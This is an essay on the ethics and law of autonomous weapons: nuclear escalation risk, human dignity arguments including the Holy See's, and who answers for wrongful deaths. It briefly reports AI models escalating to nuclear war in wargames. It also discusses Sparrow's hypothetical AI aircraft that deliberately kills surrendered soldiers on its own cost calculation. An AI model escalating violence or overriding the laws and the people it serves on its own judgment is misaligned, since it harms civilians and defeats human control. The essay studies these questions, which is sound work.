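In Payne's games, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated an already extreme move to that level. If a government's drone malfunctioned and struck an enemy, the enemy would likewise see the strike but have no way to check the government's claim that it was an accident.

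AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government seems likely to let software launch nuclear weapons, but that arms races, miscalculation and machine speed could push people into choosing war. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, the United Nations reported. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against. That doesn't mean they want automation, since the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

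### The officer who doubted his screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system and that ground radars showed nothing. He also said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered it.

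Petrov's case shows that a person can catch an error that a warning system has missed, provided they have a second source of information and a few minutes to think. It doesn't prove that Petrov prevented a war, because he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

People have also made the opposite mistake. Lin-Greenberg recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, which nearly led to American strikes on the island. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members believed the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's computer correctly recorded that it was climbing.

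These cases can't settle whether people or machines make fewer errors, because nobody has counted how often each was right. But the Cuban missile crisis shows that having time to decide can help even after someone has blundered. President Kennedy held off on an immediate strike, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day.

### What a pause costs

A pause hurts the defender if the attack is real. In RAND's wargame, the American and Japanese side had people make most decisions and machines do the fighting. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, this made that side less likely to escalate, but it let China decide when the conflict would intensify.

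To see when waiting is worthwhile, suppose a country's sensors report an attack, and q is the chance that the report is false. If the attack is real, the country loses two missile launchers for every minute it waits, so a five-minute check costs ten. If the report is false and the country strikes back at once, it starts a war that costs it the equivalent of 1,000 launchers. Assuming the check always exposes a false alarm, waiting is better when

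1,000q > 10(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above about 1%. A check that exposes only half of the false alarms raises the threshold to about 2%, and a perfect check that takes 30 minutes raises it to nearly 6%. So a country on the edge of war should usually wait, even when it is fairly sure that the attack is real.

If the two countries are already at war, a false alarm may waste only five launchers' worth of missiles. The threshold then rises to 67%, and a commander who waits for every check will soon lose his launchers. Ukrainian units under fire are in roughly this position, which is why soldiers there want faster weapons while diplomats worry about the strait in the earlier example.

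The Holy See's paper says that speed must not become the supreme criterion. Commanders can follow this principle more easily if their forces can survive a delay. Hiding and spreading out launchers might cut losses from two a minute to one every five minutes, so a force would lose six launchers instead of 60 during a 30-minute check. A ship can also shoot down incoming missiles automatically while its captain decides whether to fire back, so only the counterattack has to wait.

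## The argument from human dignity and moral judgement

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would want a person to make the decision to kill even if officers didn't need a pause to catch mistakes. They think an army wrongs people when it lets a machine choose to kill them, even enemy soldiers it may lawfully kill. Pope Francis said in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) notes that Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups had called for action against such weapons the year before.

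### The steps of the argument

Suppose a soldier is asleep in a trench. He is a lawful target, and a sniper who shot him would break no law. Two hours earlier, an enemy commander launched an autonomous weapon against any soldiers in the area. It now finds the sleeping man and kills him, and it harms nobody else. The argument that this wronged him goes as follows:

- Killing someone is permissible only if a person has weighed that life as the life of a person.
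- A machine only calculates, which is not the same as weighing a life.
- Nobody else weighed this soldier's life, because the commander did not know whom the weapon would find.
- The killing therefore wronged him, although he was a lawful target.

Short versions of the dignity argument often leave out the claim that no person weighed the targeted soldier's life. This claim is the easiest part of the argument to dispute, because the commander did consider the soldiers in the area before launching the weapon.

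A sniper can weigh the life of the man in his sights, recognising that the man has as much reason to live as he does, and still judge that the war justifies shooting him. The idea that a person should weigh a life before taking it owes a lot to Immanuel Kant, who held that people have dignity, a worth beyond any price, and that nobody may treat them merely as a means.

It is fairly safe to say that today's weapons calculate without understanding what a death means, since they only match sensor data to a profile. Some philosophers would object that brains calculate too, so a future machine might have that understanding. If one did, the argument would no longer apply to it.

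### Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, gave one of the first full versions of this argument in 2012, in the International Review of the Red Cross. He starts from the right not to be killed arbitrarily, and holds that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has determined that it is legitimate in that particular case. He compares this with a trial, where a defendant is entitled to be heard by people who consider the evidence and can be persuaded. Asaro concludes that states and soldiers have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine, however well it performs.

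Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when he reported to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He thought a human being somewhere should make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He argued that delegating the decision to machines rules out deliberation even where it is possible. He wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. He left open whether delegation is wrong in itself, but said that if it is, no level of technical competence could justify it. In the meantime, he asked states for a moratorium on autonomous weapons.

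Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, is more sympathetic to the weapons, and argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for using them in some restricted settings is stronger than critics admit. He still objects to them, drawing on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote during the Vietnam War that even enemies must treat each other as persons. Sparrow thinks that an army that lets a machine pick its victims breaks off this relationship and treats its enemies like vermin. He accepts that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as with the treatment of corpses, and he takes people's revulsion at killer robots as evidence that convention counts their use as disrespectful.

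All three would object to the killing of the sleeping soldier. Asaro would object that nobody judged whether it was legitimate, Heyns that nobody stopped to think and accept responsibility for the death, and Sparrow that the army's choice of weapon expressed disrespect for the man. Asaro's objection is the most demanding, because it requires a human to judge every killing. Sparrow's is the most vulnerable to changes in public feeling, because he would lose much of his evidence of disrespect if people came to see autonomous weapons as no worse than artillery.

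### The Holy See's version

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a party to the CCW and has raised these objections there since 2014. Its representative Silvano Tomasi argued in an address, published by Vatican Radio as *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), that autonomous weapons make war too easy and end its reliance on soldierly virtues. He also argued that a machine programmed to follow the laws of war would still not be fit to decide who lives.

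Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a letter on Church teaching titled *Magnifica humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. In it he wrote that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that the decision must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The word "opaque" extends the rule beyond autonomous weapons, because a targeting score that no reviewer can trace to its sources is opaque even if a person approves every strike.

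The Holy See applied this teaching to weapons in a position paper for the CCW's review conference, dated 19 November 2026. Its central claim, according to Daniel Payne in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, was that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. The Holy See had made a similar argument in August 2024, when Archbishop Ettore Balestrero said that autonomous weapons could never be "morally responsible entities", as Vatican News (2024) reported. Francis had said that a machine can choose among options by a rule or by statistics, but only a human being can decide.

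In October 2026, Pope Leo told a Vatican meeting on AI that machines are tools, not persons. He rejected proposals to give them legal personhood because people who suffer harm would then face "a faceless entity". Constantin (2026) reported in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* that he also said a person on a target list risks becoming a mere data point.

The Holy See gives two reasons why obeying IHL is not enough. First, the law cannot settle the prior question of whether it is legitimate to delegate lethal force at all. Second, applying the law requires judgement. Vatican News reports the argument that proportionality and unnecessary suffering require interpretation, good faith and prudence, which the Holy See calls unique and irreplaceable human virtues. The Holy See had used nearly the same words in a 2021 statement covered by Arocho (2021).

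These reasons differ more than they seem to. The objection that a machine can't really comply with the law, because the law needs human virtues, is about what machines are able to do. An engineer could answer it with a test in which software and experienced officers assess the same hundred attacks. If the software's assessments were as good, the Holy See would have to rely on its claim that delegation is illegitimate however well the machine performs. That claim is the dignity argument proper, and test results can't support or refute it.

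The Holy See's demand for real control follows from its view of judgement. It says that people must be able to question a recommendation and refuse to use force, and that supervision is only nominal where the pace of operations makes this impossible. This is because a judgement can go either way. If an officer has ten seconds for each strike and no means of checking anything, he would approve nearly any name, so his approval is almost no evidence of whether the victim's life mattered to him. On this view, the officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets did not exercise control, even though they all had the authority to refuse.

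The Holy See also wants control to remain possible when communications degrade. This requirement would be hard to meet with the Ukrainian drones that find a target by themselves after jamming cuts the link. A designer could comply by making a drone turn back or come down harmlessly when it loses contact, but then the enemy could again stop attacks by jamming.

The Holy See wants a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons, and a specific ban on those that target people or "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It would not allow autonomous weapons to cause even the civilian deaths that the rule of proportionality permits. Read literally, the ban would cover a Harpy sent against a radar with civilian technicians nearby, and would permit little besides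 missile defence and attacks on uncrewed machines.

In its position paper, the Holy See does not ask states to give up armed defence. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that in the same week Cardinal Michael Czerny said the Pope considers just war theory to be superseded, but the position paper stays out of that debate. This helps the argument with governments, since a pacifist would object to autonomous weapons simply because they are weapons. Catholics also disagree among themselves. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes his faith and his profession as on opposite sides of a moral battlefield.

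### The Martens clause and public conscience

The Holy See connects its moral claim to the law through the Martens clause, which appeals to the public conscience. It infers from the clause that conduct can be wrong even if no rule expressly forbids it. If the public conscience rejects killing by machine, a government can't defend the practice just by pointing out that no treaty bans it.

An appeal to the public conscience works only if somebody can establish what that conscience is. The Holy See cited a conference on autonomous weapons held in Vienna in April 2024 as a sign of a growing "conscience publique", but people who attend such conferences tend to be worried already. Polls are better evidence. In a late 2020 survey of 28 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 61% of respondents opposed using these weapons in war. The more recent survey by Jungherr and colleagues also suggests that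 the public opposes them.

Opposition may be shallower than such polls suggest. In an experiment that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, American respondents opposed the weapons less when they read that the weapons would protect American troops. A settled moral conviction that machines must not kill shouldn't depend on whose side the machines are on. Defenders of the clause can reply that conscience means what people believe on reflection, not what they tell a pollster. That is reasonable, but it makes the public conscience much harder to measure and lets each side claim that reflection would lead people to agree with it.

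Revulsion at a weapon sometimes fades as people get used to it. In 1139 the Church's Second Lateran Council condemned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians as hateful to God, and hardly anyone now thinks crossbows are worse than swords. In other cases revulsion leads to law. Public revulsion helped to end the use of anti-personnel mines by most countries, and the preamble to the 1997 treaty banning them acknowledges the role of public conscience. The Martens clause gives states a reason to take revulsion seriously while they negotiate, but it cannot show that the revulsion is justified. That depends on whether the dignity argument survives the objections to it.

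### Shells and mines do not recognise people either

A gunner who fires at a map reference usually can't see the people he kills, so he doesn't recognise any of them as a person. If killing without that recognition is impermissible, then most of the killing in modern wars was impermissible, and autonomous weapons are no different in this respect.

One reply is that the gunner has weighed the lives of the people at that spot, whoever they are, because he believes enemy soldiers are there and that it is worth killing them. But the commander in the earlier example believed the same about enemy soldiers in the area, so whatever excuses the gunner seems to excuse the commander as well.

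A better reply is that an autonomous weapon selects whom to kill without a person making the selection. A shell kills whoever is within range of its fragments, but an autonomous weapon kills a man because he matches a profile, and would have passed over someone who didn't. I expect many people would find that more disturbing than a shell, but it is odd to call it more disrespectful, because selection can also protect people, such as a medic whom a shell would have killed along with everyone else.

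Mines are an easier case for opponents of autonomous weapons, because most of these opponents object to mines too. They can say that a mine has always wronged the soldier who steps on it. But states banned mines mainly because mines go on killing civilians for decades after a war, so the ban is weak evidence that anyone saw killing by an automatic trigger as itself an affront to dignity.

The most defensible response is to give up the claim that somebody must weigh each victim individually. The person who orders an attack should weigh the lives of the people it may kill, based on facts that are still true when it kills them. A howitzer shell lands within a minute or two, so information about the target has little time to go out of date. A weapon that searches for soldiers over 50 square kilometres for six hours may kill people who were not there at launch, in circumstances the commander never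 considered. A weapon that searches one trench line for two minutes is much more like the shell.

This objection therefore defeats the claim that every autonomous weapon violates human dignity. A weaker claim still holds, that the wrong is a matter of degree and grows with the area and time over which the weapon searches. Asaro would probably reject this revision because he wants a human to decide in every case, but then he needs to explain why artillery is permissible.

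### The victim is dead either way

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that people use the idea of dignity too freely in this debate. He saw no reason why it should matter to the dignity of civilians whether the aircraft that threatens or kills them has a crew, and those it kills may not even know whether it does.

However, someone can wrong a person without changing what he goes through. Suppose a judge convicts a man by tossing a coin. The man is guilty, and a careful judge would have given him the same sentence. The coin toss still wrongs him, because he is entitled to have someone consider his case. Asaro has this kind of wrong in mind, and it answers the objection well where people have a right to consideration. A suspect facing the police clearly has that right, and a machine that fired because he matched a target profile would deny it to him.

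A sleeping soldier has no right to a hearing. His enemies may kill him without asking whether he personally is a danger to them, so the comparison with a trial is much weaker in war.

Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins tried to fill this gap in 2020. They argue that soldiers who go to war give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life, so a commander cannot pass that permission on to a machine. Their argument explains how a killing could wrong a lawful target, but it depends on an agreement that no soldier made explicitly, and conscripts did not even choose to fight. Soldiers who could negotiate the terms might well care more about their chances of survival than about who or what was shooting at them.

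Part of the Holy See's case avoids this objection because it concerns the people who do the killing. The Holy See told the CCW that delegating lethal decisions separates decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts", and that even in war people must stay conscious of the "fragility and misery of human nature". *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, makes a related complaint, that the person who authorised the attack never has to "look the killing in the eye". This complaint holds even if the victim would have died anyway, but it applies equally to a bomber crew at 10,000 metres.

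I think Birnbacher's objection mostly holds for combat between soldiers but not for policing. The argument that killing should weigh on those who order it holds in both settings, but it is also a reason to worry about most long-range weapons.

### Human killers often act with contempt

If dignity requires a killer to respect his victim, soldiers violate it constantly. Some of the policemen at Józefów felt contempt for the people they were shooting, and others felt pity and shot them anyway. Recognition by a human being did not help the victims, and a machine would at least not have hated them.

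In 2015, Purves and Jenkins turned this objection into an argument against autonomous weapons in a paper with Bradley Strawser, who argues that armies must not expose their soldiers to unnecessary risk. They imagine a racist soldier who joins a just war because he enjoys killing people of another race. He shoots only lawful targets, but most of us would still object to sending him because he kills for the wrong reasons. They conclude that we should also object to sending a machine, since it has no reasons at all and so doesn't kill for the right ones.

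That doesn't quite follow. The racist soldier repels us because of his hatred, and a machine has none. A more careful comparison would be a soldier who shoots lawful targets on command and feels nothing about it. Many people would find him unsettling, though probably less so than the racist. The three philosophers concluded only that a machine's lack of moral reasons counts against it, and that this could be outweighed if the machine were good enough at sparing lives.

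Another reply is that a person who kills with contempt has failed to meet a standard he could have met. We can condemn him, and some people in his position do refuse. A machine can never meet the standard, so sending one guarantees that the victim will not get the respect he is owed. This is right, but a victim who knows that the enemy's soldiers despise him may place little value on the mere possibility of respect.

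Using machines doesn't remove contempt from war, because people still write the target profiles. An army that programs drones to kill every man of military age in a town treats those men with as much contempt as a death squad would. The UN Secretary-General has described the weapons as merciless, but Independent Catholic News' *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* argues that they are "as 'merciless' as us" because they carry out our will. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) argues similarly that defenders of autonomous weapons worry too much about soldiers' anger, when some of the worst killing in history was systematic and fairly unemotional.

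The objection is still partly correct, because having a person make the decision does not guarantee respect for the victim and at most makes it possible. A bigoted officer, or a bored one clicking through a list, could satisfy a rule that only required a human somewhere in the process.

### More deaths may be the worse affront

The hardest objection to the dignity argument is that impersonal killing may save lives. In an invented example, 10,000 civilians live in a town where two armies are fighting. If human crews choose the targets, 30 of the civilians will die, and if autonomous weapons choose them, 20 will die. If a woman living there could choose between the two, she could cut her risk of dying from 0.3% to 0.2% by choosing autonomous weapons. It would be strange to tell her that she must accept the higher risk for the sake of her own dignity.

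Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, assessed the dignity arguments in 2019. She is critical of autonomous weapons, but she advised their opponents not to rely on dignity alone, because people mean different things by the word and other ways of dying in war are hardly more dignified.

Heyns would answer that the numbers don't matter if delegation is wrong in itself. Most of us accept that kind of reasoning when we say a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. But that patient would otherwise have lived and had every right to, whereas the soldiers in this example are lawful targets. The ten extra civilians who die if people choose the targets also had a right to live. An absolute ban on these grounds gives more weight to how people are killed than to the lives of those civilians.

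A more moderate defender would count the affront as one harm among others. Suppose 500 soldiers die in the fighting whoever chooses the targets, and that each unweighed killing adds a harm equal to a share w of a death. With autonomous weapons, all 520 killings are unweighed. Human crews kill 530 people, and suppose that they properly weigh only half of those lives. The machines then do less harm overall if

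20 + 520w < 30 + 265w

which is true when w is below about 4%. So someone who thinks that an unweighed death is even 5% worse than a weighed one should prefer the human crews here. The dignity argument can matter a great deal without being absolute, because it applies to every soldier who dies as well as to the civilians. On the other hand, if human crews killed 120 civilians and the machines still killed 20, w would have to exceed about 48% to favour the human crews, which is much harder to believe.

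An army also rarely has to choose between accuracy and human judgement. Much of the improvement that engineers promise comes from better sensors and guidance, which a weapon can have while a person chooses the target. Software could also block a strike a person has approved, for instance when it detects children, without being able to start one. An army has to choose mainly when jamming cuts the link to the operator, or when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to react. In those cases the objection to the dignity argument is very strong, and the argument's defenders usually accept automatic missile defence anyway.

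Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths in combat. If good evidence showed a large reduction, I think dignity alone would not justify rejecting the weapons. Without that evidence, dignity is a fair reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to delegate lethal decisions to machines.

### Whether scale adds a wrong of its own

If killing one person without weighing his life wrongs him, then killing a thousand people this way wrongs each of them. It's less clear whether the number killed adds a further wrong. The post on the ICRC's blog describes "one or thousands" of lives ending without any sense of the weight of the decision, and so seems to treat the wrong as the same in kind whatever the number.

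Scale makes it harder to avoid the wrong of killing people without weighing each death. A commander who planned to kill 2,500 soldiers and gave each of them one minute's thought would need almost 42 hours. An army could divide the work among several hundred officers, but part of the attraction of autonomous weapons is that they make so many officers unnecessary. Scale is therefore a cause of unweighed killing, but the victims are no worse off than if the same weapon had killed each of them separately.

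Killing many people seems to add a separate wrong in attacks aimed at an entire group. A government that kills all the men of an ethnic group in a city also wrongs the survivors and members of the group elsewhere, by treating all of them as people who should not exist. The law recognises this by making genocide a separate crime from murder, defined by the intent to destroy a group. Automation makes such an attack easier to carry out with few accomplices, but the additional wrong lies in the government's purpose and is the same whether it uses machetes or drones.

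Renic and Schwarz give a reason to think that scale also changes the people who use the weapons. When killing becomes a process with inputs and targets to meet, those who run it start to see the victims in its terms. An officer who sets the parameters for 5,000 strikes has a total and perhaps an error rate to consider, and may be less troubled than one who authorises a single strike. This is a plausible account of how respect for life could wear away, and the Holy See describes the same danger when it complains that AI reduces victims to data. The danger can arise without autonomous weapons, though, since planners of the bombing campaigns of the Second World War counted acres destroyed.

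The dignity argument is a poor guide to how large an attack may be, because it applies as much to the first killing that no person has weighed as to the thousandth. Someone whose main fear is a million drones in a container has better reasons to object, namely how many people could die and how few people could order the attack.

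## Who answers for a death when no person chose the target

An officer orders the launch of an autonomous weapon against troop carriers on a road behind the enemy's front line. By all reports, the civilians left a week ago. In tests, the weapon attacked the wrong vehicle about once in 200 attacks, and the army's lawyer agrees that the launch is lawful. Forty minutes later the weapon detects an old green bus with luggage under a tarpaulin on its roof, classifies it as a troop carrier and kills the eleven villagers inside, who were going home to fetch their belongings.

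In this invented case, an automated weapon fired at a bus that nobody had seen. If a gunner had fired, an inquiry would start by asking him what he saw. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine's choice of target causes a wrongful death for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

Moral blame, criminal guilt and the duty to pay compensation don't always fall on the same person, or on anyone. If a child runs out between parked cars and a careful driver hits her, the driver has committed no crime and deserves no blame, but in Germany the car's registered keeper usually still has to pay compensation.

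### What the law could hold against each of them

Government experts at the UN agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. An encyclopaedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), points out that a weapon has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most crimes require, so the person who decided to use it is a better candidate for criminal responsibility.

The programmer would be guilty of a war crime if he deliberately made the software attack buses. If he trained it on thousands of pictures of troop carriers and hardly any of loaded buses, he made a mistake, and international criminal law does not punish ordinary carelessness. A national court might try a grossly careless engineer for manslaughter. He would reply that the army had tested the weapon and accepted its error rate.

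The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so a manufacturer's main risk is having to pay damages. Product liability normally makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of negligence, but American law gives arms makers much more protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned the government of the dangers it knew about. After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued both the government and the companies involved in building the ship's air-defence system. An American appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

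The operator, say a sergeant who loaded the target profile and launched the weapon, followed an order that appeared lawful. His position would be much worse if the weapon had sent back pictures showing him the bus in time to abort. Even a person who approves the strike may be hard to blame. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes an operator under time pressure who approves an attack on a building that software has misidentified, and asks whether the fault lies with him, the developers, the commander or nobody. Much depends on what he could have checked, and reviewers who approve targets in seconds can check almost nothing.

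The commander could be guilty for his own decision to launch. The ICC's founding treaty makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that it will do them clearly excessive harm. A commander who honestly believed the road was empty did neither. One who knew buses used the road and launched without caring was reckless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in a 2003 judgment about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, but the ICC's treaty generally requires intent and knowledge, so he might well escape conviction there.

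Command responsibility, a separate doctrine, makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility because they divide the decision among the machine, its developers and its operators. A more basic difficulty is that the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. The doctrine would apply if the sergeant had deliberately loaded a profile that matched buses, but it doesn't apply to a software error.

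The state answers for what its armed forces do, and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a party that violates the protocol or the conventions to pay compensation if the case demands it. But if the army took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, its government can argue that it broke no rule and owes nothing. Families of the dead would also struggle to find a court, since one country's courts generally can't hear claims about what another country's forces did in a war.

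Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board without admitting liability, and it prosecuted nobody. The families of the people on the bus would probably do no better and might wait just as long.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that nobody would deserve moral blame for deaths caused by sufficiently autonomous weapons, a separate question from whether the law would find anyone guilty. He starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a killing and why it happened. The rules against war crimes would also mean little if there were nobody to prosecute for breaking them.

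In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. It has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the risk. Besides, a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
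- The commander's orders influence the machine but do not determine what it does. The more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to blame him.
- Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that we found morally compelling. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

An army could therefore either blame the commander unjustly or wrong the dead by blaming nobody. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, whose commanders don't control their choices but who understand too little to deserve punishment.

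The argument applies to fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow writes that if a weapon's autonomy only makes it unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the commander remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The weapon that hit the bus had no reasons of its own and failed to recognise a vehicle, so on Sparrow's account the commander is responsible for those deaths. Today's weapons are much more like this one than like the aircraft in his example.

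Michael Robillard, an American philosopher, objects to the example itself. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), he claimed that the argument depends on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He restated the argument premise by premise in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025). His objection seems hasty, because ten-year-olds make genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

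### Tolerable errors

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that children can cause deaths for which nobody is fully responsible, but deny that child soldiers are an example. Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. He is responsible for the people those children killed because he armed them and sent them to do it. It is negligent to give someone a task they are not competent to do, such as letting a learner driver go out alone. An officer who relied on a machine with unsound judgement would also be negligent.

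That answers Sparrow's example well, but the officer in the bus case was careful. Simpson and Müller address cases where people were careful by comparing weapons to bridges. Engineers must build a bridge to a certain standard, an inspector must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If they all do so and a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, the deaths are nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses.

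On Simpson and Müller's account, a public authority would set a reliability standard for autonomous weapons, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapons only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If nobody failed, any remaining deaths would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapons impermissible.

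Simpson and Müller sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban," and they attach two conditions. Civilians must face a lower risk than they would from an entirely human force, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Similarly, people who live below a new dam run a new risk that it will collapse, but they have no complaint if the dam makes them less likely to drown overall.

Comparing the weapon with human forces is a stricter test than it looks, because the risk from a whole operation depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. The comparison also assumes that the army would otherwise have sent soldiers. If it would have sent no one, the villagers gain nothing from the weapon's accuracy.

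A single death can't show whether a weapon meets the standard. Simpson and Müller make this point about mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is failing. Similarly, a weapon that hits the wrong vehicle in one attack out of 200 should make about five such mistakes in 1,000 attacks. Twelve mistakes would be suspicious, since a weapon with that error rate would have only about a 0.5% chance of making that many or more. But the mistakes would be hard to count because most of the wrecks will be in enemy territory.

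### Responsibility for taking the risk

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who works on technology and ethics, argued in 2019 that the commander is responsible after all. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen if he gave the order and would not happen if he didn't. The commander therefore controlled whether the weapon might attack anything on that road, but not whether it attacked that bus, since under slightly different conditions it would have attacked something else. Himmelreich thinks this control is enough to make the commander answerable for the risk he took.

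A person can be answerable for a death without being to blame for it. Himmelreich imagines a rescue commander who sends a team to save an injured climber, knowing that the rescue is dangerous. The climber and one rescuer die. The commander has to explain her decision to the families and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one. In the same way, the officer in the bus case can't excuse himself on the grounds that he could not have foreseen this particular error, because anyone can foresee that some errors will happen.

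Wood (2026) makes a more practical argument to the same effect in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He considers an anti-tank weapon that can't reliably tell a tank from a bulldozer. A responsible officer would keep it away from construction sites, or launch it at night when nobody is using bulldozers. If it still destroys a bulldozer, Wood thinks the officer remains responsible, because he set the area, the time and the target profile, and so used the weapon to carry out his own will. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into an occupied building and is responsible for whoever turns out to be inside.

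Wood limits this to people who act in good faith and understand the weapon, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He is more worried about software that recommends targets, because people may rely on it instead of their own judgement even though they make the final choice. If he is right, responsibility may be clearer for the officer who launched a weapon at the road than for a reviewer who clicked through a list of names.

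Himmelreich and Wood both argue that the commander is responsible for taking a risk. The commander can tell the families why he launched the weapon but not why it attacked their bus, so Sparrow would say that they are getting only half of what they are owed. But a gunner whose shell landed 200 metres short and hit the bus couldn't tell them much more.

### The gap in ordinary war

In October 2015 an American gunship crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people, mostly with reprimands and similar measures, but brought no criminal charges because it found that nobody had intended to attack a hospital. It offered families $6,000 for each person killed. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish nobody for the drone strike in Kabul that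 killed ten civilians.

People chose the target in both cases. Criminal law already leaves most honest mistakes in war unpunished, so it would be odd to object to autonomous weapons because nobody would go to prison for the bus. In an earlier paper, Wood (2024) argued that some human will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying such a weapon and for what follows.

Autonomous weapons change what investigators can find out. Investigators could ask the crew at Kunduz what they had seen and discipline specific people for specific errors. Nobody can question a program in this way, but engineers who have the weapon's picture of the bus can run it through the software a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which they couldn't do with a gunner.

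### What a thousand launches do to foresight

Suppose the officer launches N weapons, and each has a chance p of attacking a wrong vehicle. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each weapon has a one in 200 chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, the chance of at least one such mistake is 0.5% for a single weapon and over 99% for a thousand. An officer who launches one can honestly say that he did not expect to kill civilians. An officer who launches a thousand can't foresee any particular mistake, but he should expect about five, which would kill about 55 civilians if each wrong vehicle carries as many people as the bus. Launching more weapons therefore leaves him with less of an excuse for the total deaths, even though he knows less about each one.

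It matters whether the law treats this as one attack or a thousand. Each launch on its own has an expected toll of about 0.06 civilian deaths, which hardly seems worth weighing, but if the launches count as one attack, the officer must decide whether the operation is worth 55 lives. If it could destroy several hundred troop carriers, a court would probably not call 55 deaths clearly excessive, so knowing the expected toll would not by itself make him guilty of a crime.

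The software may also repeat an error. If it mistakes every green bus with a loaded roof for a troop carrier, an officer who launches ten weapons a day can stop after the first report of the error, and would be reckless to carry on. An officer who launches a thousand within an hour will have hit all the buses before he hears about any of them. A limit on the rate of launches would give him a chance to learn from a mistake, and make it fair to blame him if he didn't.

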